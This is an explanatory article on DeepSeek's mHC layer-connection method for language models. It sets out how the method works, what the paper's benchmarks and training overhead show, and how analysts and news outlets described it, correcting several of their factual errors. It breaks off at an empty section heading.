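# How analysts and the media received DeepSeek's mHC paper

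## What DeepSeek's mHC paper reported

Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC) is a method for connecting the layers of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described it in a paper dated 31 December 2025, *mHC*, which later became a poster at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The paper covered a narrow subject and came with no new model, but commentators in January 2026 drew broad conclusions from it. Some expected it to make training cheaper or create an opening for smaller companies. Others thought it marked the end of brute-force scaling, the practice of improving models mainly by adding data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Still others saw the paper mostly as a display of DeepSeek's engineering.

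The Star's *DeepSeek touts new training method as China pushes AI efficiency* (2026), a Bloomberg story of 2 January, reported that the paper listed 19 authors, with DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng last. It also said that earlier DeepSeek papers had come out shortly before major models, and reminded readers of R1.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, which anyone can download and run. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17%. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek what it means for tech stocks AI startups*, put the loss at roughly 600 billion dollars, and NBC DFW reported that no US company had ever lost so much value in a day. The exact cost of R1 came out only that September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek spent the equivalent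 of 294,000 US dollars on R1's own training, on top of about 6 million for the base model, while rival models probably cost tens of millions. A cheap DeepSeek product had therefore moved markets a year before mHC, which DeepSeek published at the end of 2025 as a design for one component, with no price.

### Residual connections

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it carries a long list of numbers, a vector, up through the stack, and every layer computes something from that vector. In almost all modern models the layer's result does not replace the vector. The network adds the result to it:

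$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$. The layer's calculation, $F$, is either attention, which brings in information from other tokens, or a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The plain $x_l$ on the right is the residual connection, and the running total that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream.

After many layers, the vector at the top equals the vector at the bottom plus everything the layers in between have added. The bottom vector still has a coefficient of exactly 1, a property researchers call the identity mapping. Engineers like it because it helps most in training, when correction signals (gradients) travel back down the same path and would otherwise fade before they reached the early layers. Yang and Gao (2026), in *mHC-lite*, trace the idea from ResNet, a 2016 image-recognition network, to the transformer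 design and then to language models such as GPT-3 and Llama.

The arrangement has a weakness, which a team at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set out to fix. Networks also rescale their vectors to a standard size at each layer, and *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between two places to do it. If the network rescales before each layer, the vectors in the deeper layers become very similar to one another and extra layers contribute little. If it rescales afterwards, that problem eases but the gradients start to vanish again. Either way, the designer fixes in advance how strongly a layer's input counts relative to its output. The ByteDance team wanted the network to learn those strengths.

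### Hyper-Connections

Their method, Hyper-Connections (HC), keeps several residual streams side by side instead of one. Four is the usual number. The update becomes:

$$x_{l+1} = H^{res} x_l + H^{post} F(H^{pre} x_l)$$

Now $x_l$ is a small table with one row for each stream, and each row is as long as the old single vector. At every layer the network takes these steps:

1. It forms a weighted sum of the four streams, using the four weights in $H^{pre}$, to get one vector of normal length.
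2. It runs the layer's calculation $F$ on that vector, exactly as before.
3. It spreads the result back over the four streams, using the four weights in $H^{post}$.
4. It mixes the four old streams with each other, using the four-by-four table of weights $H^{res}$, and adds the result of step 3.

The network copies its input into all four streams before the first layer and adds the streams together after the last. The weights are learned, starting from values that make the network equivalent to one with ordinary residual connections. In the better-performing version, the weights depend partly on the vector passing through, so the mixing changes from token to token. With one stream and every weight set to 1, the equation reduces to the ordinary residual connection.

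HC is attractive because the computationally heavy part, $F$, stays the same size. In a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, Zhu and colleagues counted 13.36 billion arithmetic operations per token without HC and 13.38 billion with it. The model with HC learned faster. Another of their test models reached the ordinary version's performance 1.8 times sooner, and on many measures it needed only half the training text. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, rose from 41.8 to 47.8. A single stream with learned weights did slightly worse than the ordinary model, four did clearly better, and eight added almost nothing over four, which is presumably why DeepSeek also used four.

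Counting only arithmetic somewhat understates the method's overhead, because a chip must also fetch four streams from memory instead of one and write them back. Six months later, the ByteDance team itself acknowledged in *Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) that HC increases memory-access overhead, and proposed splitting the existing vector into parts instead of widening it. Raschka, in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, likewise suspects that the practical overhead comes more from memory traffic and complicated code than from arithmetic.

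### How small gains compound

DeepSeek's researchers raised a different objection, that HC gives up the identity mapping. In an ordinary network, the early vector reaches the top with a coefficient of 1. HC multiplies it by every $H^{res}$ along the way, and nothing forces their product to stay near 1.

Suppose the mixing table for two streams has 0.8 and 0.3 in its first row and 0.3 and 0.8 in its second, so each row sums to 1.1. If both streams hold the value 10, one mixing step turns both into 11, and 84 steps multiply the signal by 1.1 to the power of 84, or about 3,000. Rows that sum to 0.9 are no better, because 84 steps shrink the signal to about one seven-thousandth of its original size.

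DeepSeek measured a peak gain of nearly 3,000 when it trained a 27B model with HC. The gain is how much a chain of mixing steps can multiply a signal on its way up (the row sums of the combined table) or a gradient on its way down (the column sums). The 84 steps are only an illustration. The 27B model has 30 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, which makes about 60 mixing steps, and an average amplification of 1.14 per step would reach 3,000. The figure is also a maximum, so most signals in the network grew by less. But DeepSeek also found that when the largest gain in a table was high, the other entries tended to be large too, so the problem was not confined to one path.

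This contrasts with the ByteDance results, in which HC was more stable than the ordinary model. Zhu and colleagues saw no spikes in the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) in any of their runs with the token-dependent version of HC, while the loss of their ordinary 7B model spiked often. DeepSeek's explanation is scale, which is plausible because its model was about four times as large. But the two groups also used different model designs and data, and DeepSeek's ordinary model was stable to begin with, which made HC look worse by comparison. A single 27B comparison can't separate these causes.

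### The constraint in mHC

mHC keeps the four streams and the four steps and restricts which mixing tables the network may use. $H^{res}$ must be a doubly stochastic matrix: a table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column sums to 1. The "manifold" in the name is the set of all such tables.

If the table above instead had 0.7 and 0.3 in the first row and 0.3 and 0.7 in the second, and the streams held 10 and 2, one mixing step would give 7.6 and 4.4. The total is still 12, and neither number exceeds 10. Any doubly stochastic table preserves the total, and because each row sums to 1, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones and cannot exceed the largest of them. The columns also sum to 1, so the same limit applies to gradients in the backward pass. Multiplying two doubly stochastic tables gives another doubly stochastic table, so these properties hold over 60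 steps as well as over one. With a single stream, the only doubly stochastic table is the number 1, which is the ordinary residual connection.

One drawback is that repeated averaging makes the streams more alike. After ten repetitions of the step in the example, both streams hold almost exactly 6. DeepSeek's researchers present this mixing as a robust way to fuse information across streams. The network can slow it by learning tables that mix very little, and each layer also adds new material. Still, the constraint rules out some combinations that HC could learn, such as subtracting one stream from another. mHC also keeps the weights in $H^{pre}$ between 0 and 1 and those in $H^{post}$ between 0 and 2, so that positive and negative weights cannot cancel each other's signals.

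A network's tables are not doubly stochastic by default, so mHC converts them using the Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure, published in 1967. It first takes the exponential of every entry to make it positive. Then, in each round, it divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum. Dividing the rows moves the column sums away from 1 again, but by less each round. For a table of positive entries with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the columns sum to 0.97 and 1.03 after one round, and to 0.999 and 1.001 after two. DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds.

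Twenty rounds usually bring the row and column sums close to 1, but some tables converge very slowly. Yang and Gao give a three-by-three example in which two of the rows hold nearly all their weight in the first column, with entries of one ten-trillionth elsewhere. Rescaling each of those rows to sum to 1 pushes the first column's sum back towards 2, and the tiny entries grow only a little each round. After 20 rounds the first column still sums to about 1.8 and the other two to about 0.59. Entries at least that far apart in size also appeared in about 28% of the tables that went into the procedure when Yang and Gao trained small mHC models of their own.

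The guarantee is approximate in practice. Each round ends by rescaling the rows, so the rows sum to 1 and the leftover error is in the columns. DeepSeek accordingly found that the gain for gradients differed slightly from 1 at each step. Over the whole depth of the 27B model, the gain peaked at about 1.6, compared with nearly 3,000 for HC.

### Keeping the extra cost to 6.7%

Four streams mean more data to store and move, and a good part of the paper describes ways to reduce this overhead. DeepSeek's engineers merged operations that would otherwise each have read the streams from memory and written them back. For the step that adds a layer's result to the mixed streams, merging cut reads from 13 units per token to 5 and writes from 12 to 4, where one unit is a normal-length vector. To save memory, they also discarded many intermediate results and recalculated them when needed during training,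 which required some extra computation.

Communication between chips was the other difficulty. Large models do not fit on one chip, so DeepSeek splits the layers into stages on different machines. Using four streams roughly quadruples the data sent from one stage to the next. The engineers rearranged the schedule so that the chips could calculate while the data was in transit.

With DeepSeek's optimizations, training with mHC took 6.7% longer than training the same model without it, so a 30-day run would take about 32 days. That is a small overhead for a residual stream four times as wide. But the figure is specific to DeepSeek's setup, as Raschka points out in a separate explainer on mHC, and a team without those optimizations should expect a larger overhead.

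### Experiments and benchmark scores

DeepSeek tested mHC in pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The test models followed the mixture-of-experts design of the company's earlier DeepSeek-V3, in which the network uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Layers | Training tokens |
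|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.61 billion | 12 | 39 billion |
| 9B | 1.66 billion | 18 | 105 billion |
| 27B | 4.14 billion | 30 | 262 billion |
| 3B, long run | 0.61 billion | 12 | 1.05 trillion |

The researchers trained three versions of a 27B model: an ordinary baseline, one with HC and one with mHC. The mHC model's final loss was 0.021 below the baseline's, meaning it gave the correct next token about 2% more probability on average. Zhu and colleagues had reported reductions of 0.022 to 0.028 from plain HC in their 7B models. The data and designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the constraint does not increase the gain from extra streams. The mHC model's gradients also stayed about as steady as the baseline's, unlike the HC model's.

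The researchers used the smaller models to test whether mHC's advantage holds as models grow. The advantage shrank slightly from 3B to 27B parameters, which they describe as "only marginal attenuation". Three sizes are few for identifying a trend, and the largest is modest. The scaling curves also compare mHC only with the baseline, so they don't show how HC would have performed across the same range.

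The researchers then ran the three 27B models on eight standard benchmarks. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Baseline | HC | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP | Reading a passage and reasoning over it | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic word problems | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
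| MATH | Competition mathematics | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

mHC beats the baseline on all eight, by about 4.5 points on average. But so does HC, by about 3.6 points. Roughly four fifths of the improvement was therefore already there in ByteDance's method, and adding the constraint contributed about 0.9 points more. Most of that comes from BBH, DROP and TriviaQA. On four of the other benchmarks mHC leads HC by 0.6 points or less, and on MATH it is slightly behind.

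Leads that small may well be noise. The table gives only one score per model, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary if DeepSeek trained the same model again. Benchmark scores can fluctuate even within a single training run. Zhu and colleagues left several tests out of their analysis because results changed by more than 20% between neighbouring checkpoints. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gaps of 4.0 to 7.2 points between the baseline and the two multi-stream models on BBH, DROP, GSM8K, MATH and MMLU.

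The case for mHC over HC rests mainly on stability, and the evidence for that is indirect because the paper contains no run in which HC failed outright and mHC succeeded. The HC model had a peak gain of nearly 3,000 and unsteady gradients, but it still finished training and beat the baseline on every test. DeepSeek reasonably worries that the same behaviour could make a larger and longer run collapse halfway through, wasting a great deal of money.

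### What the paper leaves unmeasured

The paper contains no figure for money saved. Its only overhead figure for the method as a whole is the 6.7% increase. A model that learns more from each token could still cost less to train to a given level of quality, but working that out would require converting the 0.021 improvement into an equivalent amount of computing power, which DeepSeek's researchers did not do.

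DeepSeek did not report results for a model as large as those leading companies sell. It wrote that "in-house large-scale training experiments" supported its conclusions, but gave no sizes, curves or scores for those experiments. In January 2026, the largest model for which outside readers had results was the 27B model. DeepSeek later built mHC into its V4 models.

The 6.7% figure also doesn't cover the cost of running a finished model. A model with mHC has to carry and mix four streams for every token it processes or generates, and some of DeepSeek's savings, such as discarding intermediate results and recalculating them for the gradients, apply only to training. For a company that serves millions of users, the cost of running a model can matter as much as the cost of training it.

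## Techzine's highway comparison and other explanations for lay readers

Several writers used roads to explain mHC to readers who had never heard of a residual connection. The IT news site Techzine took the comparison furthest by basing a forecast on it. Its article *DeepSeek breakthrough gives LLMs the highways it has long needed* is undated but probably dates from January 2026, because it treats GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 as the current models and DeepSeek-R2 as still to come.

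Techzine began by saying that language models improve with size but can't grow forever, so researchers look for ways to get more out of smaller ones. It wrote that mHC "builds highways within AI models where previously only backroads existed". It described ordinary residual connections as safe but only "a simple 1-to-1 conduit". HC had offered a richer flow of information since September 2024 but made models unstable, and in Techzine's account mHC made the idea workable.

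### How well the comparison fits

Techzine's highway comparison is decent for a one-line summary. Four streams can carry more varied information than one, and "1-to-1 conduit" is close to literally true, since a residual connection passes on exactly the vector it receives. "Backroads" is less apt, because a backroad is slow and winding, while a residual connection is the most direct route through the network.

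In terms of Techzine's highway comparison, mHC does build more roads, because it has four streams where an ordinary model has one. Techzine is therefore wrong to add that "instead of building more roads, it makes the roads themselves intelligent". DeepSeek's researchers also present the width of the residual stream as something to scale up separately, alongside computation and training data.

Techzine was still partly right, because extra streams are useless by themselves. *mHC* reports a preliminary experiment on plain HC in which DeepSeek switched on the learned weights one group at a time. The network started with four streams, equal fixed weights and no mixing, which made it equivalent to an ordinary one because all four streams held the same vector throughout. Learned mixing between the streams then cut the loss by 0.022. Adding learned weights for reading from the streams brought the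 total reduction to 0.025, and adding those for writing back brought it to 0.027. In ByteDance's tests, learned weights on a single stream hadn't helped. So the gain needs both the additional roads and the learned connections between them.

"Intelligent" presumably refers to the way the weights adapt to each token, which HC's weights also did. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues at Huawei tested how much this matters in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a later DeepSeek model built with mHC. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing all mixing between streams from the first 22 of the model's 43 layers raised perplexity by 41%. When the researchers kept the mixing but froze each table of mixing weights at its average, so that it no longer responded to the token, perplexity rose by only 0.2% and the average score on six benchmarks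 fell by a quarter of a point. At least on these measures, the model depends heavily on mixing between streams but very little on adapting that mixing to each token.

Techzine also claimed that until mHC, "the only way to make a model smarter was to make it bigger". The article's opening contradicts this by crediting R1 with top results at far lower cost. HC had also improved models without making them noticeably bigger, more than a year before mHC.

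### Highways, lanes and guardrails

Other writers reversed the comparison and described the old residual connections as highways. In *DeepSeek mHC*, a 4 January article for the data-science site Analytics Vidhya, Bansal (2026) compared them to express lanes and described HC as widening the highway. Madamala, in *mHC: Rethinking the Neural Highway*, published by Towards AI, also called them highways, but said they feel like "narrow, one-lane country roads" as models approach a trillion parameters. In Madamala's version, HC opened four lanes without speed limits or lane markers, and mHC added a "safety rail". The road theme predates this coverage, as DeepSeek's paper cites *Highway Transformer*, from 2020, among earlier work on wider residual streams.

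Madamala's version is the most accurate of the three about who contributed what. ByteDance introduced the extra lanes, and DeepSeek added the rule that keeps them safe. His version also resolves the disagreement over backroads, because a residual connection is direct like a highway but has the limited capacity of a country road.

Bansal extended the comparison to the three sets of weights, describing $H^{pre}$ as the entrance ramp, $H^{post}$ as the exit ramp, and $H^{res}$ as a manager directing traffic between lanes. If the lanes are the streams, the ramps are reversed, because $H^{pre}$ takes information off the streams and into a layer, and $H^{post}$ puts the result back on. The ramps do help show that each layer handles only one lane's worth of traffic however many lanes there are, which the other road comparisons miss.

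Bansal also wrote that performance "dramatically dropped" when DeepSeek switched off the traffic manager and kept the ramps. The paper's table contains no such run, because DeepSeek switched on the mixing first and never tested the other two groups without it. The experiment also used plain HC, so its result may not carry over to mHC. Under mHC's constraint, the mixing averages the streams. They start out identical, so averaging them changes nothing until unequal write weights make them differ.

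No road comparison captures what went wrong in HC, because its mixing could enlarge a signal a little at every step, while changing lanes doesn't increase the number of cars. Bansal compared HC to a room that yells a message 3,000 times louder each time someone passes it on. The total is right, but the 3,000-fold increase built up over the whole network rather than happening at each step. Madamala's other comparison, a mixing bowl, works better because stirring moves the contents around without changing the amount. A doubly stochastic table has the same property.

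In V4-Flash, the bowl comparison fits the lower half of the network and the lane comparison fits the upper half. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the mixing happens in the first 22 layers, while the remaining 21 mostly carry each stream forward separately. Removing the mixing from those later layers raised perplexity by only 1.9%. The four lanes also carry unequal traffic. A typical attention or feed-forward step reads from and writes to mainly about two streams, though which stream dominates changes with depth. The less-used streams still matter, since perplexity rose by 12 to 14% when the researchers let each step read from only its two most heavily weighted streams, or write to only two. With three streams, it rose by at most 2.7%.

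SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek develops mHC AI architecture to boost model performance* (2026), a news report of 1 January, did not use the highway comparison. It described a residual connection as a shortcut that lets a gradient travel between distant layers, and mHC as a way to keep gradients stable as they travel. Both statements are correct. But the report never mentioned parallel streams, so it explained why an mHC model might train smoothly without explaining why it might perform better.

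### Techzine's cautions about rivals

Techzine noted that outsiders didn't know how GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Claude 4.5 worked, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic "could be far ahead" of anything in the paper. It said R2 might suddenly become the frontrunner, depending on its scale and on whether other companies had secretly developed the same thing. The true value of mHC, it wrote, "remains to be seen".

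The suspicion was reasonable for Google, and some of the relevant work was already public. In June 2025, six months before the mHC paper, Google released Gemma 3n, a small open-weight model for phones and similar devices. TransformerLens' *gemma3n module*, a documentation page for a tool that researchers use to inspect models, describes Gemma 3n's layers as running on a "4-stream residual" built with a technique called AltUp. Gemma 3n also includes LAuReL, which *LAUREL* (Menghani, Kumar and Kumar) presents as a generalised residual connection that can replace the ordinary kind. DeepSeek's paper cites that work. Google Research's *Supercharging transformer residual connections*, a post of November 2026, describes another replacement, DeepCrossAttention, which uses learned weights to combine the outputs of earlier layers. Google presented it at ICML 2025 and reports that models reach the same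 quality up to three times faster with it.

None of these methods is mHC, and none of them shows what is inside Gemini 3. Google dropped AltUp from the next generation, Gemma 4, which suggests that parallel streams had no clear advantage. Hugging Face's *Welcome Gemma 4* counts AltUp among "complex or inconclusive features". DeepSeek released its mHC models as V4 rather than R2.

### The forecast of good models on modest hardware

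Techzine wrote more confidently about small models. It said that what was known about mHC would "undoubtedly" lead to effective ones, and that combining mHC with mixture-of-experts might allow high-quality models to run on local devices or modest hardware.

The argument behind this is sensible, but "undoubtedly" was too strong. If mHC makes a model of a given size better, a smaller mHC model might perform as well as a larger ordinary one. DeepSeek's results are somewhat encouraging, since mHC's advantage in loss was slightly greater at 3B parameters than at 27B. But DeepSeek published benchmark scores only for the 27B models, and it didn't show a small mHC model matching a larger ordinary one.

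mHC certainly doesn't shrink a model. The usual obstacle on a laptop or phone is memory, because the device has to hold the model's parameters, and mHC adds a few. By the paper's formulas, a model with V4-Flash's dimensions needs about 34 million extra parameters to produce its mixing, reading and writing weights. That is around 0.01% of its total of 284 billion, so the increase is trivial, but it isn't a saving.

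Mixture-of-experts doesn't solve the memory problem either. V4-Flash uses only 13 billion parameters for each token, which makes it fast for its size, but the next token may need different ones, so the machine has to keep all 284 billion available. Even at half a byte each, they take up 142 gigabytes. Techzine's combination therefore gives a model that needs little computation for its size and, with mHC, answers somewhat better, but it would fit on a phone only if it were designed to be small.

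Gemma 3n is a useful comparison because it used four streams on modest hardware before mHC existed. Its two versions have 5 and 8 billion parameters but run in as little as 2 and 3 gigabytes of memory. Sanseviero and Ballantyne (2025), in *Introducing Gemma 3n*, attribute the low memory use mainly to per-layer embeddings, which let a device keep a large share of the parameters in ordinary memory instead of the scarcer memory of its AI chip. They credit AltUp and LAuReL only with "architectural efficiency" and give no figure for either. Gemma 4 also came in two sizes for small devices, but did not use AltUp.

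DeepSeek's later hardware savings also came from sources other than mHC. According to zartbot (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash*, the September 2026 model of that name keeps a version of mHC, but its main advance is a fourfold compression of the attention cache, the stored data that lets a model refer back to earlier text. The model also needs only 20 of its 40 layers to read a prompt. Both changes reduce the computation or memory needed to run the model, which mHC was not meant to do.

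### Factual slips in the coverage

Some errors in the early coverage were harmless. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Kicks Off the Year With New Paper Introducing the mHC Architecture* (2026), for instance, dated the paper a day late. Other errors concerned the paper's results.

| Coverage | What DeepSeek's paper reports |
|---|---|
| SiliconANGLE: mHC has a "hardware overhead" of 6.27% | Training takes 6.7% longer |
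| SiliconANGLE: DeepSeek compared mHC with HC at three model sizes, and mHC did better across eight benchmarks | Results for HC only at 27B, where HC is slightly ahead on MATH |
| Bansal: the advantage grew slightly with more compute | The advantage shrank slightly |
| Bansal: gains of 7 to 10 points on hard reasoning tests | A largest gain of 7.2 points, and an average of about 4.5 |
| Techzine: with too many Hyper-Connections, a model "stops learning" | The HC model finished training and beat the baseline on all eight benchmarks |

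The wrong percentage hardly matters, because the difference between 6.27% and 6.7% is about three hours on a 30-day training run. The word "hardware" is more misleading. SiliconANGLE gave the figure straight after saying that HC greatly increases memory requirements, so a reader would naturally conclude that mHC needs about 6% more memory, a total DeepSeek did not publish.

In January 2026, SiliconANGLE also dated HC to "last September" (2025), which was a year too late. The mistake makes mHC look like a quick repair to a new idea, but HC had been public for about 15 months. That was long enough for rivals to have worked on it too, which makes Techzine's suspicion about them more plausible.

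The errors about scale could mislead anyone thinking of using mHC in a large model. SiliconANGLE's readers would believe that mHC had beaten HC at three sizes, but DeepSeek published that comparison at only one. Bansal got the direction of the trend wrong, and called the supposed growth "incredible" because many design tricks help less as models get bigger.

The error with the largest effect is the idea that HC didn't work. Techzine wrote that such models stop learning, and Bansal wrote that they "suddenly collapse". DeepSeek did see the HC model's loss jump unexpectedly around step 12,000, but the model kept learning. Bansal also listed mHC's scores beside the baseline's and left out HC's. Readers of either article would credit DeepSeek's constraint with the whole improvement over an ordinary model, although plain HC accounted for about 3.6 of the 4.5 points.

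## The claim that mHC makes pretraining cheaper

IBM and several news outlets focused more on the savings mHC might bring than on how it works, which was the main subject for Techzine and the other explainers. The index page of IBM's online magazine Think, titled *Let's create smarter business*, lists an article by Aili McConnon headlined "Did DeepSeek just make training cheap?" asapdba reposted the article as *DeepSeek's new architecture and why it matters* (2026), dated 29 January.

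McConnon more or less accepted the claim. The article first says cautiously that mHC "could" make training much more efficient, then that it "brings down the cost of pretraining", and in the last paragraph that DeepSeek is "significantly reducing" that cost, to the benefit of smaller companies. It gives no figure for the saving.

Chris Hay, a Distinguished Engineer at IBM, made a more careful argument in the same article. He paraphrased DeepSeek's question as "how do I get more bang for my buck during pretraining?" and added that "model training is the expensive part". A model can be better for the money even if it costs slightly more to train. His emphasis on pretraining fits DeepSeek's disclosures about R1, whose base model accounted for about 95% of the combined training cost. IBM's earlier article *DeepSeek's reasoning AI shows power of small models, efficiently trained* quotes Hay as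 impressed by the 5.5 million dollars DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3, although his colleague Kate Soule warned that this figure might not be the whole story.

At the start of January, the South China Morning Post announced a "race to train bigger models for less". OODA Loop's *DeepSeek kicks off 2026 with paper signalling push to train bigger models* (2026), a brief with a nearly identical headline, presents mHC as part of DeepSeek's effort to make its models more cost-effective while competing with richer US rivals. That fairly describes the company's motives, but "bigger models for less" is inaccurate as a description of the method, because a big model costs more to train with mHC than without it. mHC can save money only if it lets a smaller model or a shorter training run match the results of a larger one.

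Bloomberg's story, as carried by The Star, said DeepSeek's researchers aimed at "reducing the computational and energy demands" of training. *mHC* contains no such claim. Its conclusion mentions "signal energy", but that refers to the size of the numbers passing through the network, not to electricity. Bloomberg also quoted the paper's phrase about "rigorous infrastructure optimization to ensure efficiency", which may be where the confusion started. The phrase refers to engineering that keeps the overhead of four streams low. This engineering makes mHC more efficient than a careless version of the same idea, but not more efficient than an ordinary model.

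Wei Sun, principal analyst for AI at the research firm Counterpoint, correctly described mHC as adding to the cost of training, whereas McConnon described it as lowering the cost. In Business Insider's *China's DeepSeek kicked off 2026 with a new AI training method* (2026), Sun said that DeepSeek had combined various techniques to minimize the extra cost, and that even with a slight increase the method could yield much higher performance.

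Some of this disagreement is about what "cheaper" means. It could mean that each training step costs less, that fewer training runs fail, or that a model needs less computation to reach a given quality. The evidence for each is quite different.

### Cost per training step

mHC makes each step more expensive. With DeepSeek's overhead of 6.7%, a company that rents its chips by the hour pays that much more for the same number of steps. On a run that would otherwise cost 5.5 million dollars, that is about 370,000 dollars.

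Most of the added training time comes from moving data. *xHC* (2026), a report from a group that includes Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, puts the additional arithmetic at only 0.6% for a 10B model with mHC. Even after DeepSeek merged operations, four streams move about 18 vectors' worth of data per token at each attention or feed-forward step, six times as much as an ordinary residual connection. Training time rises by only 6.7% in total because most of it is spent on the layers' own calculations.

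mHC may slow training more for other teams than it did for DeepSeek. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), which proposes a rival way of widening the residual stream, reports that its method kept 91.7 to 93.1% of an ordinary model's speed and was more efficient than mHC. Even at 93.1%, training takes 7.4% longer, so mHC presumably lengthened those researchers' training by more than DeepSeek's 6.7%. However, their models were small, and they had less reason than DeepSeek to optimize mHC.

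McConnon also wrote that DeepSeek's models scaled without adding "significant computational burden". That is accurate, but a small added burden does not make pretraining cheaper.

### Fewer failed runs

PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Takes a Shot at AI Cost Structure*, an undated article from a payments-industry news site, made a different case for savings. When the training of a large model becomes unpredictable, developers extend the run, restart failed attempts or add redundancy, all of which use compute without directly improving the model. A method that keeps training steady could therefore save money even if each step costs slightly more. Unlike McConnon's article, PYMNTS's also said that DeepSeek had not disclosed any specific savings.

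The logic is sound. If a 30-day run collapses on day 20 and the engineers have to restart from the copy saved on day 15, they lose five days, or about 17% of the planned run. That is two and a half times as much time as mHC would have added. A company that expects even one such failure might reasonably use mHC as insurance.

According to PYMNTS, DeepSeek believes that instability causes many of the inefficiencies that drive up training costs in general. The paper argues more narrowly that adding unconstrained streams creates an instability and that the constraint removes it. Its evidence concerns HC. Fewer failures could plausibly make mHC cheaper to train than HC, but DeepSeek demonstrated a risk of failure rather than an actual failure, since its HC run finished.

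The case that mHC makes pretraining cheaper is much weaker when the comparison is with an ordinary model. DeepSeek's ordinary 27B model was already stable, so mHC had no wasted training time to prevent. Stability alone would make mHC cheaper only if the ordinary run it replaced lost more than 6.7% of its time to failures, or two days in every thirty. Some teams may have runs like that, but loss spikes like those ByteDance saw in its ordinary 7B model waste little training time if the model recovers by itself.

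mHC doesn't remove every source of instability either. It lets a layer write its result into a stream with a weight of up to 2, and many such writes in a row can produce extreme values in a very deep network. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a modified mHC intended to prevent this. Its developers gradually lowered the multiplier from 2 to 1 during pretraining. That is a small change, but it suggests that a team adopting mHC should still budget for some trouble.

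### Less compute for the same quality

Hay and Sun were talking about value for money. An ordinary 27B model could also achieve mHC's 0.021 reduction in loss with more compute, and we can value mHC by how much more it would need. The following illustration uses assumed inputs and is not a measurement.

The usual starting point is a 2022 study of scaling by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which DeepSeek's paper cites. They trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

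$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, and $D$ the number of training tokens. $A$ and $B$ are constants. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms add up to the reducible loss. If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and training tokens, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.154. The 0.154 comes from the formula's two exponents, since 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) is about 0.154.

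Now assume that DeepSeek's ordinary 27B model had 0.5 of reducible loss left. This is a guess, but not a wild one. The Hoffmann formula gives about 0.48 for a model that uses 4.14 billion parameters per token and trains on 262 billion tokens, as DeepSeek's did. The conversion then takes four steps:

1. mHC lowers the reducible loss from 0.5 to 0.479.
2. To match that, the ordinary model must cut its own reducible loss by a factor of 0.5 / 0.479, or about 1.044.
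3. Its compute must therefore grow by a factor of 1.044 to the power of 1/0.154, or about 1.32.
4. The mHC run takes 6.7% longer, so the net advantage is 1.32 / 1.067, or about 1.24.

The small reduction in loss, 0.021, is equivalent to a factor of 1.32 in compute because loss falls slowly as compute increases. With these inputs, doubling the compute would lower the loss by only about 0.05, and mHC achieves two fifths of that with almost no extra compute. To match that loss, the ordinary model would have to be about 15% larger and train on about 15% more text.

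A net factor of 1.24 means that the mHC model needs about 81% of the ordinary model's training time, a saving of roughly a fifth. The result depends heavily on the assumed reducible loss:

| Assumed reducible loss | Extra compute the ordinary model needs | Net factor after mHC's overhead | Saving in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.60 times | 1.50 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.32 times | 1.24 | 19% |
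| 0.7 | 1.22 times | 1.14 | 12% |

The exponent is the other weak point. Hoffmann and colleagues derived it from models that use all their parameters on every token. DeepSeek's test models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of them, so it isn't obvious which parameters to count. Counting all 27 billion instead of the 4.14 billion in use gives a reducible loss of about 0.38 and raises the saving to about 26%. Loss per token also depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, and DeepSeek and DeepMind differ on both.

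Taking the exponent from one study and the irreducible loss from another is also unreliable, because researchers fit the two together. *xHC* assumes an irreducible loss of 0.72, which leaves its ordinary 18B model with about 1.08 of reducible loss. Combining that reducible loss with the DeepMind exponent would shrink mHC's net advantage to a factor of 1.06, a saving of 6%. But the curve in *xHC* has its own exponent, so the combination describes neither group's models.

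mHC's advantage in loss was slightly smaller at 27B than at 3B, but that isn't a sign that the saving in compute shrinks with scale. The 27B run used about 45 times as much compute, and an ordinary model at that scale has much less reducible loss left. With the same exponent, a constant saving in compute would have made the gap in loss shrink by about 44%. DeepSeek called the actual decline marginal, so by this estimate the saving would grow with scale, though the evidence for that is thin.

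### Measured savings

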